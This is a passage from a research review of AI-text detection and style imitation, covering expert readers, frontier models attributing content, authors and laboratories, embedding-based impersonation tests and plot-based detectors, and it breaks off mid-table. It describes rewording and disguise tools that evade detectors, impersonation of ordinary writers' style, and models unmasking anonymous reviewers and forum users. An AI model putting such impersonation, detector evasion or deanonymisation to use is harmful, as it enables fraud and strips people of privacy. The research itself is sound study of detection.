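The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, pointing to words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure came next, at 36%, and included lists of exactly three items and the pattern "not only … but also". About a quarter of explanations mentioned grammar, and a similar share mentioned originality. Many also discussed quotations, because the experts quoted in AI articles tend to sound like each other and as polished as the rest of the article.

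The inexperienced readers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI. They expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when in fact machines write more grammatically. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, so they mistook many journalists' writing for AI output. Porter and Machery's participants made a similar mistake when they took difficult poems for machine output.

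Even the experienced readers missed a lot. About two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah, but only one of the five readers noticed the names. Another focused on whether the quotations sounded natural, and another on how the article flowed. Because they relied on different clues, they tended to make different mistakes, which helps explain why their combined vote was so much more accurate than their individual judgments.

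How people acquire this skill is less clear. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment in which training raised readers' accuracy on GPT-3's text only to about 55%. Davis may therefore have been too optimistic in expecting ten labelled poems to teach people what ChatGPT's verse looks like, though GPT-3 lacked the assistant style that makes later models easy to recognise.

The main experiments contained no fiction, but in the pilot, readers judged 30 human stories from a Reddit forum and 30 AI ones. Russell and colleagues' averages imply that the one experienced reader identified 29 of the 30 AI stories, while the other four identified 62.5%. The human stories were easier to tell from AI writing than published fiction would be, because the Reddit writers used capitals, swearing and abbreviations such as "u" for "you", and nobody had told the model to do the same.

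### Wording and content judged separately

Language models were poor detectors in early 2025. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the readers' guide, it caught about three quarters of the AI articles overall, but almost none from the last batch. By late 2026 the best models had overtaken most specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models one document at a time, without web access, tools, samples of anyone's writing or a list of candidates. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer co-wrote this paper too.

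Desai and colleagues asked each model who had come up with a document's content and, separately, who had written its wording. Either could be a person or a model, which gives four combinations. The team tested all 72 models on 860 documents, including news, essays, fiction and peer reviews. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did best. The table compares it with five other leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and with IdeaLens, the detector that Rajendhran and colleagues trained on outlines.

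| Wording | Content | Documents | Fable 5.2, wording correct | Fable 5.2, content correct | Five other models, content correct | IdeaLens, content correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 229 | 100% | 100% | over 99% | 100% |
| Human | AI | 50 | 100% | 98% | 30–80% | 68% |
| AI | AI | 287 | 97% | 89% | 89–94% | 84% |
| AI | Human | 294 | 81% | 99% | 96–98% | 93% |

The second row is the hardest test of whether a model can separate content from wording, because a model that judged only by wording would call these documents entirely human. Gemini 4 Argon called 70% of them entirely human, while Fable 5.2 recognised the AI content in 49 of the 50. The sample is small, and IdeaLens's true rate could be from about 54% to 79%, but Fable's lead is too large to be chance. All 50 documents are short stories from a single dataset, in which people retold a model's story in their own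 words, so the result may not hold for essays or novels.

One of the 50 is a fable about a lantern and a firefly. Fable 5.2 estimated the AI share of the story's content at 90%, based on several stock choices and a moral stated at the end. It estimated the AI share of the wording at 10%, because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size". Vara thought a grammatical mistake was the best sign that she had written her journal passage, and the experienced readers in the earlier study also associated small errors with human writing.

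The imitations of Vara and of the fifty authors belong to the last row, since the models were given the content and supplied the wording. Fable's 81% on wording is its lowest score in the table, but part of the shortfall comes from the datasets labelling any human text that has passed through a model as AI wording. In the lightest edits of one dataset, the model changed a median of 2% of the words.

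The models also had to list their evidence, and they treated hedged assertions as a sign of AI wording, explicitly stated themes and morals as signs of AI content, and precise factual or technical detail as a sign of human content. Earlier analyses of AI writing had found the same traits, so the explanations are at least plausible descriptions of the texts, but they are weaker evidence of what produced the verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, argued for about one human text in ten that a date in it showed it was older than language models. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, its verdicts changed no more often than when they ran the same text twice. Different models also mostly cited the same evidence about a document but agreed much less about which piece was decisive.

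The prompt strongly affected judgments of content. When asked a bare question, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol attributed the content of 23% of human texts to AI. That fell to 2% when the prompt included definitions and asked for evidence before the verdict. When judging wording, the best models now very rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people, and Pangram flagged none. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The organisers cleared the author in June after examining drafts, time-stamped documents and notes (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*).

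Bradley Emi, who co-wrote the Desai paper, works for Pangram Labs, which also gave the project free credits. The main finding doesn't favor the company, since GPT-6.1 Sol does about as well as Pangram's detector and costs $27 per thousand documents instead of $376. But some of the checks depend on Pangram. When the researchers tested the models on news published after the models' release, they had no independent record of who wrote the articles, so they used Pangram's labels as the answers.

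### Naming the person

Desai and colleagues then asked the models to name the human author of a text, again with no candidates to choose from. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so it can't have memorised the answers. One of the paper's authors had helped run the conference's programme and had ethics approval to study the reviews. Fable also correctly named the account for 31% of recent Reddit comments. When its stated confidence was at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

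Success depended heavily on how much the author had published. Fable identified the author of 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a forum over the previous year, and 2% of comments by users with no posts there in that period. The test also included 206 new short stories and novel excerpts. Fable named the author of 4% of the pieces by writers without a profile on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. It named the author of half the pieces by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there, and of all the pieces by writers with more.

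A model's own rating of its familiarity with a writer predicted its success better than the public measures did, where the researchers could compare them. They asked for the rating in a separate query that gave only the writer's name. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92% of stories by writers it had rated as well known to it, 20% of those by moderately familiar writers, and none of the 91 by unknown writers.

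Fable named the author of 13 of 30 stories over 4,000 words, but only 4 of 29 under 500 words. Length may not explain the whole difference, because better-known writers may also publish longer pieces. Nearly all the imitations that human readers have judged are under 500 words.

Some of these identifications rest on subject matter. Reviewers often reveal who they are by citing their own papers. Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 on 34 new papers on language technology. Given five keywords and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, it named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. Given the full text and asked to name the author, it succeeded for 76% of the papers. Topic therefore explains a good part of the success, and the rest could come from the wording, the argument or the choice of references.

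In another test, Gemini 4 Argon rewrote texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. Opus 5.5's success at identifying authors on Reddit fell from 17% to 10%. But it named the author of 32 out of 34 stories by writers it had rated as very familiar, and still named an average of 27.5 after the rewriting. Most of what identified these writers evidently survived the rewording, perhaps because traces of their style remained, but more likely because well-known fiction writers are also recognisable by what they choose to tell. That supports Vara's doubt that an author's style is confined to the sentences.

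### Naming the laboratory

AI texts also contain signs of which company made the model. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each identified the right laboratory for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. The three models gave similar descriptions of the styles: GPT's texts contain hedging and rely on aphorisms, Claude's have dry wit and treat opposing views charitably, and Gemini's contain strings of adjectives and clichés.

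They did much worse on texts from the other eight laboratories, where even Fable was right only 35% of the time. All three attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Yet Fable correctly attributed 93% and 77% of the texts by two earlier Kimi models to Moonshot. The newer model's writing had become more like Claude's in some way, and Desai and colleagues point out that training on Claude's output would produce this result.

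Fable identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The text that existing models trained on can contain little of a new model's writing. Human readers have the same problem when a new model writes differently from the ones they know, as happened to the reader fooled by o1-Pro's writing.

### Prompted and fine-tuned imitations

These results suggest that even when ordinary readers in the earlier experiments scored at chance, the texts may have differed in ways that other readers would find obvious. ChatGPT's poems and GPT-4's Lovecraft imitations came from assistants, and experienced readers would probably have recognized much of this output as AI writing. Readers who don't care about a difference can also appear not to see it. In the fifty-author experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained writers tended to reject passages with high Pangram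 scores, but general readers did not.

Asking an assistant to imitate a novelist does little to hide its writing from a good detector. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave three leading models five passages by each of 99 authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. Three commercial detectors missed almost none of the texts that the models wrote from a plain request, 1% to 5% of the imitations of fiction writers, and 24% to 29% of the imitations of scientists. Scientific prose may leave less room for the habits that reveal an assistant. Desai and colleagues included Epoch AI's dataset in their collection, but their main scores pool it with thousands of other documents.

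Nobody appears to have tested whether experienced people or frontier models can detect imitations by a model fine-tuned on a known author. Desai and colleagues used 24 datasets, none of which is described as containing such imitations. The closest evidence comes from the fifty-author experiment, in which an older version of the Pangram detector failed to flag 29 of the 30 fine-tuned passages.

Strong readers may well do worse on such passages than on ordinary AI text. The experienced readers relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure, which fine-tuning on a novelist's books changes directly. The models' cues about content would help little because the outline came from the real author, although AI stories can also differ from human ones in how they are narrated. The passages might still contain mistakes about the author's world, such as the misplaced slang that Junot Díaz noticed. Finding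 those mistakes takes knowledge of the author, which a frontier model often has but the five experienced readers may not.

That knowledge could also lead a reader to attribute an imitation to the author. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum, and then asked Opus who had written them. Of the 166 users it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments, it named 45% from at least one imitation. It named none of the users it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. Because the same model wrote and judged the comments, it may have been recognising its own caricature. But a reader who knows an author well can evidently attribute a good imitation to the author, as Dennett's experts did with the robot answer, and a model that can name Joyce Carol Oates from a new story might do the same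 with a fine-tuned model's imitation of her.

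## Imitating the wording of ordinary writers from short samples

A frontier model may have learned Joyce Carol Oates's style in training, but most people have published too little for that. To imitate one of them, a model has to rely on a few samples in the prompt. Few readers know an ordinary person's style well enough to judge an imitation, so researchers mostly use software. Forensic linguists want to know how far they can trust this software, because criminals have sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead the police.

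### How software compares two texts

The software first computes a style embedding for each text, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts by the same person. LUAR, the program used for most of the results below, was trained on millions of Reddit posts. As Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, such training moves the embeddings of texts by one author closer together and those of texts by different authors further apart, even when the subjects vary. No one specifies which writing habits the embeddings should capture. General-purpose embeddings work less well. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that they separate authors only weakly to moderately.

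The software then treats the two lists, u and v, as arrows and measures the cosine distance between them:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The software attributes the texts to one author if the distance is below a threshold.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026) set the threshold in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* using Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average (an angle of about 37 degrees), and two by different people were 0.371 apart (51 degrees). A threshold of 0.265 best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. Given one pair of each kind, LUAR would rate the same-author pair as closer 96% of the time. Judging a single pair is harder, and about 12% of pairs fall on the wrong side of the threshold if the distances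 follow bell curves of equal width. The threshold applies only to LUAR and these texts, since the best thresholds for the six embedding programs they tried ranged from 0.12 to 0.40.

### One hundred reviewers and six models

Gupta and Ishihara then picked the 100 reviewers whose reviews were most alike, with six reviews of about 700 words from each. They divided each person's reviews into two groups of three, gave a model one group at a time, and had it review a kind of product that none of the three samples covered. They used two prompts. In the simple one, they asked the model to learn the person's style. In the more detailed one, they mentioned sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. Six models, all current in January 2026 and since replaced, wrote 400 reviews each. An imitation succeeded if its distance from its samples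 was less than 0.265.

| Model | Mean distance (simple, detailed prompt) | Success rate | Sentences copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305, 0.296 | 29%, 36% | 743, 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385, 0.370 | 2%, 3% | 11, 17 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.448, 0.450 | 0%, 0% | 2, 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.466, 0.451 | 0%, 0% | 13, 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487, 0.480 | 0%, 0% | 34, 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447, 0.532 | 3%, 0% | 38, 2 |

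The reviewers' own texts would have succeeded every time, because Gupta and Ishihara chose only people whose reviews were all within the threshold of one another. Four of the models wrote reviews that were further from their targets than two random reviewers are from each other, and Claude's were about as far from their targets as two random reviewers are. The detailed prompt made little difference, except that Grok did worse with it.

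Five of the six models did better with people whose samples were more alike. This suggests that they would do even worse with less consistent writers, but part of the effect may come from the measure itself, since a new text tends to be further on average from varied samples than from similar ones. The models did not do reliably better or worse with people whose styles were more unusual.

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found a similar gap with 50 bloggers. With its scores converted to distances, sets of posts by the same blogger were 0.24 apart and sets by different bloggers were 0.37 apart. Imitations by Qwen 3, a fairly small open model, were 0.49 to 0.52 from the bloggers they imitated. Yet its imitations of two different bloggers were only 0.14 apart, closer than two sets of posts by one person. The samples did shift the model's style a little for each blogger, since LUAR was good at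 identifying which imitations had the same target.

Some of this gap may arise because the bloggers wrote whatever they liked, while the model was instructed to write a short post from a summary. For example, one blogger marked an anniversary with a list of links to posts from the year before. The model's version opened with "Cheers!!!" and continued with reflections on growth and change.

### How copying can raise the score

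Gemini's lead is mostly due to copying. With either prompt, it copied between three and four sentences per review word for word from the samples, and it altered others only slightly. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". The detailed prompt told Gemini not to copy, but this made little difference.

The distance measure can't distinguish copying from imitation, and it can give copying a better score. Texts by the same reviewer were 0.13 apart on average across the 100 reviewers. A program that returned one of its three samples unchanged would be at distance 0 from that sample and about 0.13 from each of the other two, an average of 0.09. A new review by the real person would average about 0.13, so the copy would score better. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that a similarity score needs a separate check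 for copied text.

Such a check should allow for some repetition, because people also reuse their favourite sentences. Gupta and Ishihara compared two groups of reviews by each reviewer and found 58 exact matches in total, or about one for every five reviews. DeepSeek, and Grok with the simple prompt, copied sentences from their samples at roughly that rate. Claude and the GPT models did so less often. Gupta and Ishihara also report that people reuse phrases more than any model except Gemini. But they compared three human reviews with three others, and only one generated review with three samples, so the human texts had more chances to match.

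A model can also score well on a style test by following a written description of the style. Sawant had a language model list five style traits for each blogger, then check whether new texts had them. Imitations based on a written profile of the blogger's style had 54% of the traits, compared with 43% for the bloggers' own posts. The profile and the list of traits both came from asking a language model what stood out in the blogger's posts, so an imitation that followed the profile would tend to have the listed traits.

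### Emails, news, forums and blogs

Subject matter can also make an imitation look better than it is. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used texts by 400 people. For each person, models were given five writing samples and a summary of another text by that person, and they wrote a new version of the text from the summary. A verification program then tested whether the new version and the original had the same author. Four of the models also wrote versions from the summary alone.

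| Kind of text | Judged same author, with samples | Judged same author, without samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The models scored very high on news, but almost as high without seeing any of the journalist's writing. The program must have been responding largely to the shared subject or to the conventions of news reports, so these scores are weak evidence that the models imitated personal style. Gupta and Ishihara reduced this problem by changing the product category. Samples mattered more for emails. When a second program had to name five likely authors out of 150, its list included the right person for about 60% of the imitations written with samples, compared with under 30% of those written without them.

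Using ten samples instead of two barely helped. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse, perhaps because those samples showed less of the person's range. When the researchers supplied up to the first 50 words of the real text, the detector GPTZero classified more of the continuations as human, but they were not consistently closer to the author.

Prompting also failed against the several verification programs tested in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026). More elaborate attacks can do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite a study by Alperin and colleagues in which impersonation with open models succeeded up to 78% of the time. An imitation that fails such a test can still do harm, because the recipient of a fake email is unlikely to measure how closely it matches earlier ones.

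### What the models match and what they miss

An embedding distance doesn't show which of a writer's habits the model missed. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) measured particular features of style instead, though for famous writers. Given only a person's name and a topic, three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) wrote poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

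One measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, computed here with GPT-2. A perplexity of 64 means that GPT-2's average loss was the same as if each token had been one of 64 equally likely options. The table gives the median for each set of texts.

| Writer | Real texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman | 82 | 59 | 69 | 83 |
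| Wordsworth | 111 | 62 | 100 | 111 |
| Trump | 65 | 38 | 52 | 32 |
| Obama | 64 | 28 | 25 | 18 |

The imitations were usually more predictable than the real texts. Claude's imitations of Whitman's poems were an exception. They matched the typical predictability of the originals but varied less. The middle half of Whitman's poems covered a range of 49 points on this measure, compared with 23 for Claude's imitations. Readability, which depends on the length of words and sentences, shows the same pattern. The typical imitation of a Trump tweet was about as easy to read as a real one, but the real tweets varied two to three times as much.

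The imitations also had a narrower vocabulary. Alsadhan's figures imply that 3,000 real Trump tweets contain about 5,100 different words, while each model's 3,000 imitations contain between 600 and 1,400. The imitations covered only economics and healthcare, which may explain part of the difference.

Tone was often wrong as well. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores are more cheerful, Obama's median tweet scored 20 and the imitations scored 78 to 97. Alsadhan attributes this cheerfulness to post-training, but Gemini's Trump tweets scored only 3, so that model seems to have exaggerated his negativity. The real Trump and Obama tweets have the same median, 20.23, which is probably the score the program gives a text with no emotional words. If so, the models erred largely by adding emotion to tweets that would have had none.

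The evidence on common words such as "the" and "of" is mixed. In Sawant's experiment, the imitations matched the bloggers' use of these words about as well as the bloggers' own posts did. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), which reports the same figures, notes that this measure barely distinguishes one blogger from another, so a good match is weak evidence of successful imitation. In the Caragiale experiment, Dinu and colleagues compared the use of common words in the original novel and its continuations. The similarity to the original was 0.66 for Albala's continuation and 0.47 to 0.63 for the six models' continuations.

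People also change these habits to suit the occasion. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared student essays with Wikipedia entries. The human essays and entries differed clearly in their use of common words. ChatGPT-3.5's versions differed much less, by an amount that depended on the prompt. ChatGPT also used more nouns than people did and fewer common words, except for "and".

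Trivial differences in punctuation can distinguish people's writing from models' writing. Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to sort reviews by source, and it was right about 87% of the time using only words and word pairs. Its most useful clues included "I've", "don't" and "you're", each of which appears twice in the list, most likely because the program counted straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. Schwitzgebel's team made quotation marks uniform for the Dennett quiz. If Gupta and Ishihara did not do the same with apostrophes, this difference may also have increased the distances between people and models.

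### Editing a draft until it sounds right

People who start from a model's draft might fix these problems themselves. In a study by Baumler and colleagues, 81 people supplied details for personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote drafts from these details, and the participants edited them until the texts sounded like their own writing. They also wrote texts for other occasions without help.

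Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation closer to the participants' unaided writing, as measured with LUAR, but the edited texts still resembled the model's writing more than the participants' own, by 1.4 standard deviations. The participants nevertheless rated the edited texts as just as typical of themselves as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future.

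The measurement may exaggerate how much of the model's style remained, because participants wrote the unaided texts for different occasions, and people write differently in an apology than in a eulogy. LUAR may also count habits that people don't regard as part of their style. Many of the successful edits were small, such as changing "assistance" to "help" or using nonstandard punctuation. Typos made the texts more like the participants' own writing. Some participants added clichés, so removing every cliché would not make every writer's draft sound more like them.

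The correlation between how much a text felt like the participant's own writing and its measured similarity to that writing was only 0.24. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that a text matches their usual style.

### Fine-tuned models

The imitations described so far all came from prompted models. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated detector flags in the fifty-author experiment, so it might also close much of this gap.

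In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a separate GPT-2 model on each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than the other seven did. Training on only the common words or only the remaining words also worked, though less well. This suggests that a model trained with the loss used in imitation learning can learn an author's habits, including ones that have little to do with subject matter. But predicting an author's sentences is easier than writing a page that could pass for the author's.

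In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write sentences in the style of Dickens, Austen, Twain, Alcott and Melville. They report that a classifier trained on the novelists' real sentences found their distinctive patterns in the generated ones. This shows that the imitations differ from one another in the ways the novelists do. Sawant's prompted imitations also did, but they were still far from any human writer.

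*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports the largest improvement. An automated judge gave the models low to moderate scores for similarity to the authors' work before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the scores for writing style and narrative voice were close to the maximum in both English and Dutch. The study concerns copyright infringement. A model that had memorised the authors' texts would also score highly, so this result needs the same check for copying as the Gemini result.

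Ordinary writers may not have enough text for fine-tuning, even if it works for novelists. Gupta and Ishihara gave their models about 2,100 words by each reviewer. The smallest training set in the fifty-author experiment, from two published books, was roughly 300 times as large. Wang and colleagues left out fine-tuning partly because of this shortage of text and partly because keeping a separate model for every user would be expensive.

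## AI stories recognised by plot and narration

In most of the imitation experiments, the model worked from a summary or an outline. A model that receives only a premise must invent the events and decide how to narrate them. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, tested whether a program could recognise AI stories written from a premise without using their prose style. They did not ask the models to imitate anyone, so their results concern the choices models make by default.

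### Ten thousand premises

The comparison used 10,272 human-written short stories from published anthologies. Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced each one to a short writing prompt that kept its main characters, setting and themes and gave a target length. Five models then wrote a story from each prompt, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The stories averaged about 4,750 words, more than ten times the length limit in the fifty-author experiment.

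To choose what to compare, the researchers had GPT-5.1 fill in a form for each of 600 stories, covering features such as plot, characters, setting and the order of events. GPT-5.1 then compared the forms for the six versions of each premise and proposed multiple-choice questions whose answers tended to differ between versions. Removing duplicates left 304 questions, such as how often the story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered all of them for every story. For the main test, the researchers dropped 47 questions that depended on prose style and trained a classifier on the answers to the other 257.

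The classifier scored 93.2 out of 100 on new stories, measured by macro-F1, which gives human and AI stories equal weight even though five in six were by AI. The published figures imply that it recognised about 89% of the human stories and 98% of the AI ones. A classifier that used only questions about style scored 85.8. The best programs that used the full text scored nearly 100, so wording is still the better clue, though the classifier identified most stories without it.

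Thirty of the questions, used alone, gave a score of 84.8. Three of them illustrate the pattern:

| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments explicitly on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| The story has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Characters' emotions appear mainly through their bodies | 38% | 81% |

The strongest single sign of AI was that a story stated its themes or morals more openly. Human stories moved around more in time, had more morally ambivalent protagonists, and named real books and authors about twice as often. Removing every question about characters, the most informative group, lowered the score by only 1.2 points, because the features tend to occur together.

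Some of these features are partly a matter of wording. A writer can say that a character was afraid or describe a tightening chest and cold sweat without changing the event. Gemini also answered the questions from the full text of each story, so the prose could have influenced its answers about plot. Whether a story has subplots is more clearly a choice about content.

Anthology editors had also chosen the human stories from among many, and editors have reason to reject a story that resembles ten others. The researchers kept whatever the models wrote, so part of the difference may be between published fiction and first attempts. The score was the same when Russell and colleagues compared human and AI stories of similar length, so length does not explain the difference. The score also stayed the same when they removed premises for which a model might have memorised the original story.

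### Changing the words

If the classifier relies on plot and narration, rewording a story should make little difference. StoryScope tested this by having Gemini edit 278 Gemini-written stories to remove clichés, purple prose and other common faults of AI writing. The classifier's score fell from 95.5 to 93.9.

*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) repeated the study on company blog posts, with 2,250 human posts from before ChatGPT and five AI versions of each. Structural features, such as whether a post states its thesis before the first section, gave a score of 97.0. Each model then reworded its own posts while keeping every claim. This removed 73% of the original 13-word sequences, but the score fell only to 96.1.

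The rewording was a weaker attack than those numbers suggest. Madler's separate classifier for style also lost only one point, from 88.1 to 87.1, so the models had evidently replaced their phrases with others in much the same style. A commercial tool for disguising AI text had a larger effect on IdeaLens, the detector that Rajendhran and colleagues trained on outlines. IdeaLens caught 90% of AI essays before the tool was used and 58% afterwards. But only 43% of the points in the essays' outlines remained, so the tool had changed the content as well as the words.

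### Stories people wrote from a model's plot

A more direct way to separate content from wording is to have one party plan a text and another write it. IdeaLens can be used to test the resulting texts, though its training began with labels for who wrote the words. Nobody has records of who came up with the content of a million documents, so Rajendhran and colleagues used a million web documents that Pangram had classified as written by a person or by a model. They assumed that whoever wrote the words had usually supplied the content too.

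IdeaLens learned from paraphrased outlines of these documents. A second detector, ProseLens, learned from the full text of the same documents, with the same labels. The detectors differ only in their input, so any disagreement between them comes from using outlines instead of the full text.

For a dataset called TwiceTold, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, wrote 50 stories of about 500 words from one-line prompts. Software turned each story into an outline of 8 to 12 plot points, with notes on genre, themes and perspective. Seventeen computer science students and faculty wrote their own stories from the outlines, without seeing the model's versions. They worked in person, which made it harder to use AI secretly. They were told to keep the order of events, leave nothing out and add only minimal detail. They kept 94% of the outline points, but their stories averaged 837 words, and about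 a fifth of the content was new.

People had replaced every sentence in the model's 50 stories. ProseLens had flagged all 50 originals but flagged none of the rewritten versions. IdeaLens still attributed the content of 34 rewritten versions to AI, so the model's plan was recognisable in most of them.

TwiceTold lacks a control set of stories that the same people wrote from outlines of human stories, so some of the 34 verdicts might reflect the effect of following a short outline closely. IdeaLens very rarely flags ordinary human writing, but ordinary writers aren't told to follow an outline closely.

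Some of the evidence was also rather superficial, because it came from names, which are content choices but have little to do with how a writer constructs a plot. The model often named its characters Mara and its towns Bellweather, and the writers kept the names. When the researchers replaced these with random names, IdeaLens's average probability of AI content for the stories fell from 80% to 69%.

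### What IdeaLens learned and where it fails

Given one human outline and one AI outline, IdeaLens rates the AI one as more AI-like about 99% of the time. Shuffling the points makes almost no difference, but the figure falls to 60% when IdeaLens is given only the role of each point, without its description. IdeaLens therefore relies on the content of the points and hardly at all on their arrangement. The arrangement can still help distinguish AI outlines from human ones, since a smaller model trained only on the roles reached 91%.

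Most of what it learned comes from non-fiction. Details in human outlines tend to support the point, as when a camera reviewer complains that the battery hatch won't open while the camera is on a tripod, whereas an AI review praises a speaker's audio quality in terms that would suit any speaker. People also mention costs and limits, and include some details that serve no purpose. A lesson that would fit any story counts as a sign of AI, which is consistent with the moralising narrators in StoryScope.

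Of the 16 TwiceTold stories that IdeaLens missed, 12 had elements of fantasy or science fiction, and the writers of the missed stories had generally added events or details of an imagined world. When the researchers gave IdeaLens the full text of the 50 stories, it flagged only three. They suspect that the full text shows more of the writers' own details. If so, small choices that an outline leaves out, like the dents in the carpet in the piano scene, can outweigh a borrowed plot.

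IdeaLens also detects fewer stories by newer models. It caught 97% of stories by the five StoryScope models, but 79% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, 63% by GPT-6 Astra and 51% by Claude Fable 5.1. The newer models may plan stories more like people do, or they may just plan them differently from the models IdeaLens was trained on. The second possibility is enough to explain the drop. Pangram still flagged at least 99% of the same stories.

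### The policeman who gives directions

In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the story without its ending and asked for 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

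Any one of these endings might seem fresh, because readers can notice the repetition only after reading many of them. This could help explain why readers of AI fiction disagree so much about how original it is.

To measure the repetition, Xu and colleagues cut a story into short segments. They stopped it after segment j, had a model continue it many times, and counted the share of continuations that contained something like a later segment i. GPT-4 made these comparisons, ignoring names and minor details. If that share is p(i, j), the uniqueness score of segment i is

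SG(i) = Σⱼ λʲ [−log p(i, j)] / Σⱼ λʲ

The sum runs over every stopping point before segment i, and λ is a constant below 1, so early stopping points count more. They do because a plot point that a model reproduces from the opening alone is more predictable than one it reproduces only after the story has led up to it. As in the training loss, the logarithm makes a plot point add more to the score the rarer it is among the continuations.

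Xu and colleagues applied the measure to 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and from plot summaries of television episodes, using GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. The models' stories often combined plot elements that reappeared in other continuations, including those by the other model. The plots of the human stories rarely reappeared. The scores agreed moderately well with people's ratings of how surprising each segment was.

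This comparison favours the human writers because it doesn't measure how often people would write the same thing as each other. It shows only that models seldom write what a particular person wrote. Kafka wrote one ending to the story, while GPT-4 wrote a hundred. If a hundred people had finished it, many of them would probably have had the policeman give directions too.

StoryScope provides some of the missing evidence, because its human stories come from a large number of published works. The human version of a premise was the most unusual of the six in 58% of cases, compared with 17% expected by chance. StoryScope measured how unusual a story was by its distance from the 25 most similar stories in the collection. Five in six stories in the collection were by AI, so an AI story was likely to have closer neighbours anyway. But human stories were also about a fifth more spread out around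 their own average than AI stories were, and this measure doesn't depend on the number of stories in each group.

### Do repeated plots mean that a model has no purpose?

The AI stories in StoryScope were, if anything, more single-minded than the human ones. Their subplots and flourishes served a central theme more consistently, and the protagonist's own choices settled the outcome in 69% of them, against 46% of the human stories. These features fit badly with the conclusion a reader might draw from seeing the second left fifty times, that the model wrote without a purpose. Repetition can also be deliberate, as it is when a writer of formula romances reuses a plot.

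Cautious sampling is not a good explanation for the Kafka result, because Xu and colleagues set the temperature to 1, at which a model picks each word with exactly the probability it has assigned. GPT-4 therefore did assign that much probability to the policeman giving directions. Some of that probability may come from post-training, which made stories more predictable in Nik Khah and Bahreini's small models. Learning to be helpful might well lead a model to write helpful characters, including policemen. The StoryScope and TwiceTold stories all came from assistants, so neither dataset can separate the effect of post-training from that of imitation. Comparing the plots that a base model and its post-trained version write from the same premises would separate the two effects.

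Prompts that give little detail are easier to assess. For a test called IdeaShift, Rajendhran and colleagues collected 237 web documents written by people and 263 written by models. They then had GPT-5.6 models write new versions from prompts that included more and more of the original plan.

| What the prompt contained | Content flagged as AI, human original | Content flagged as AI, AI original |
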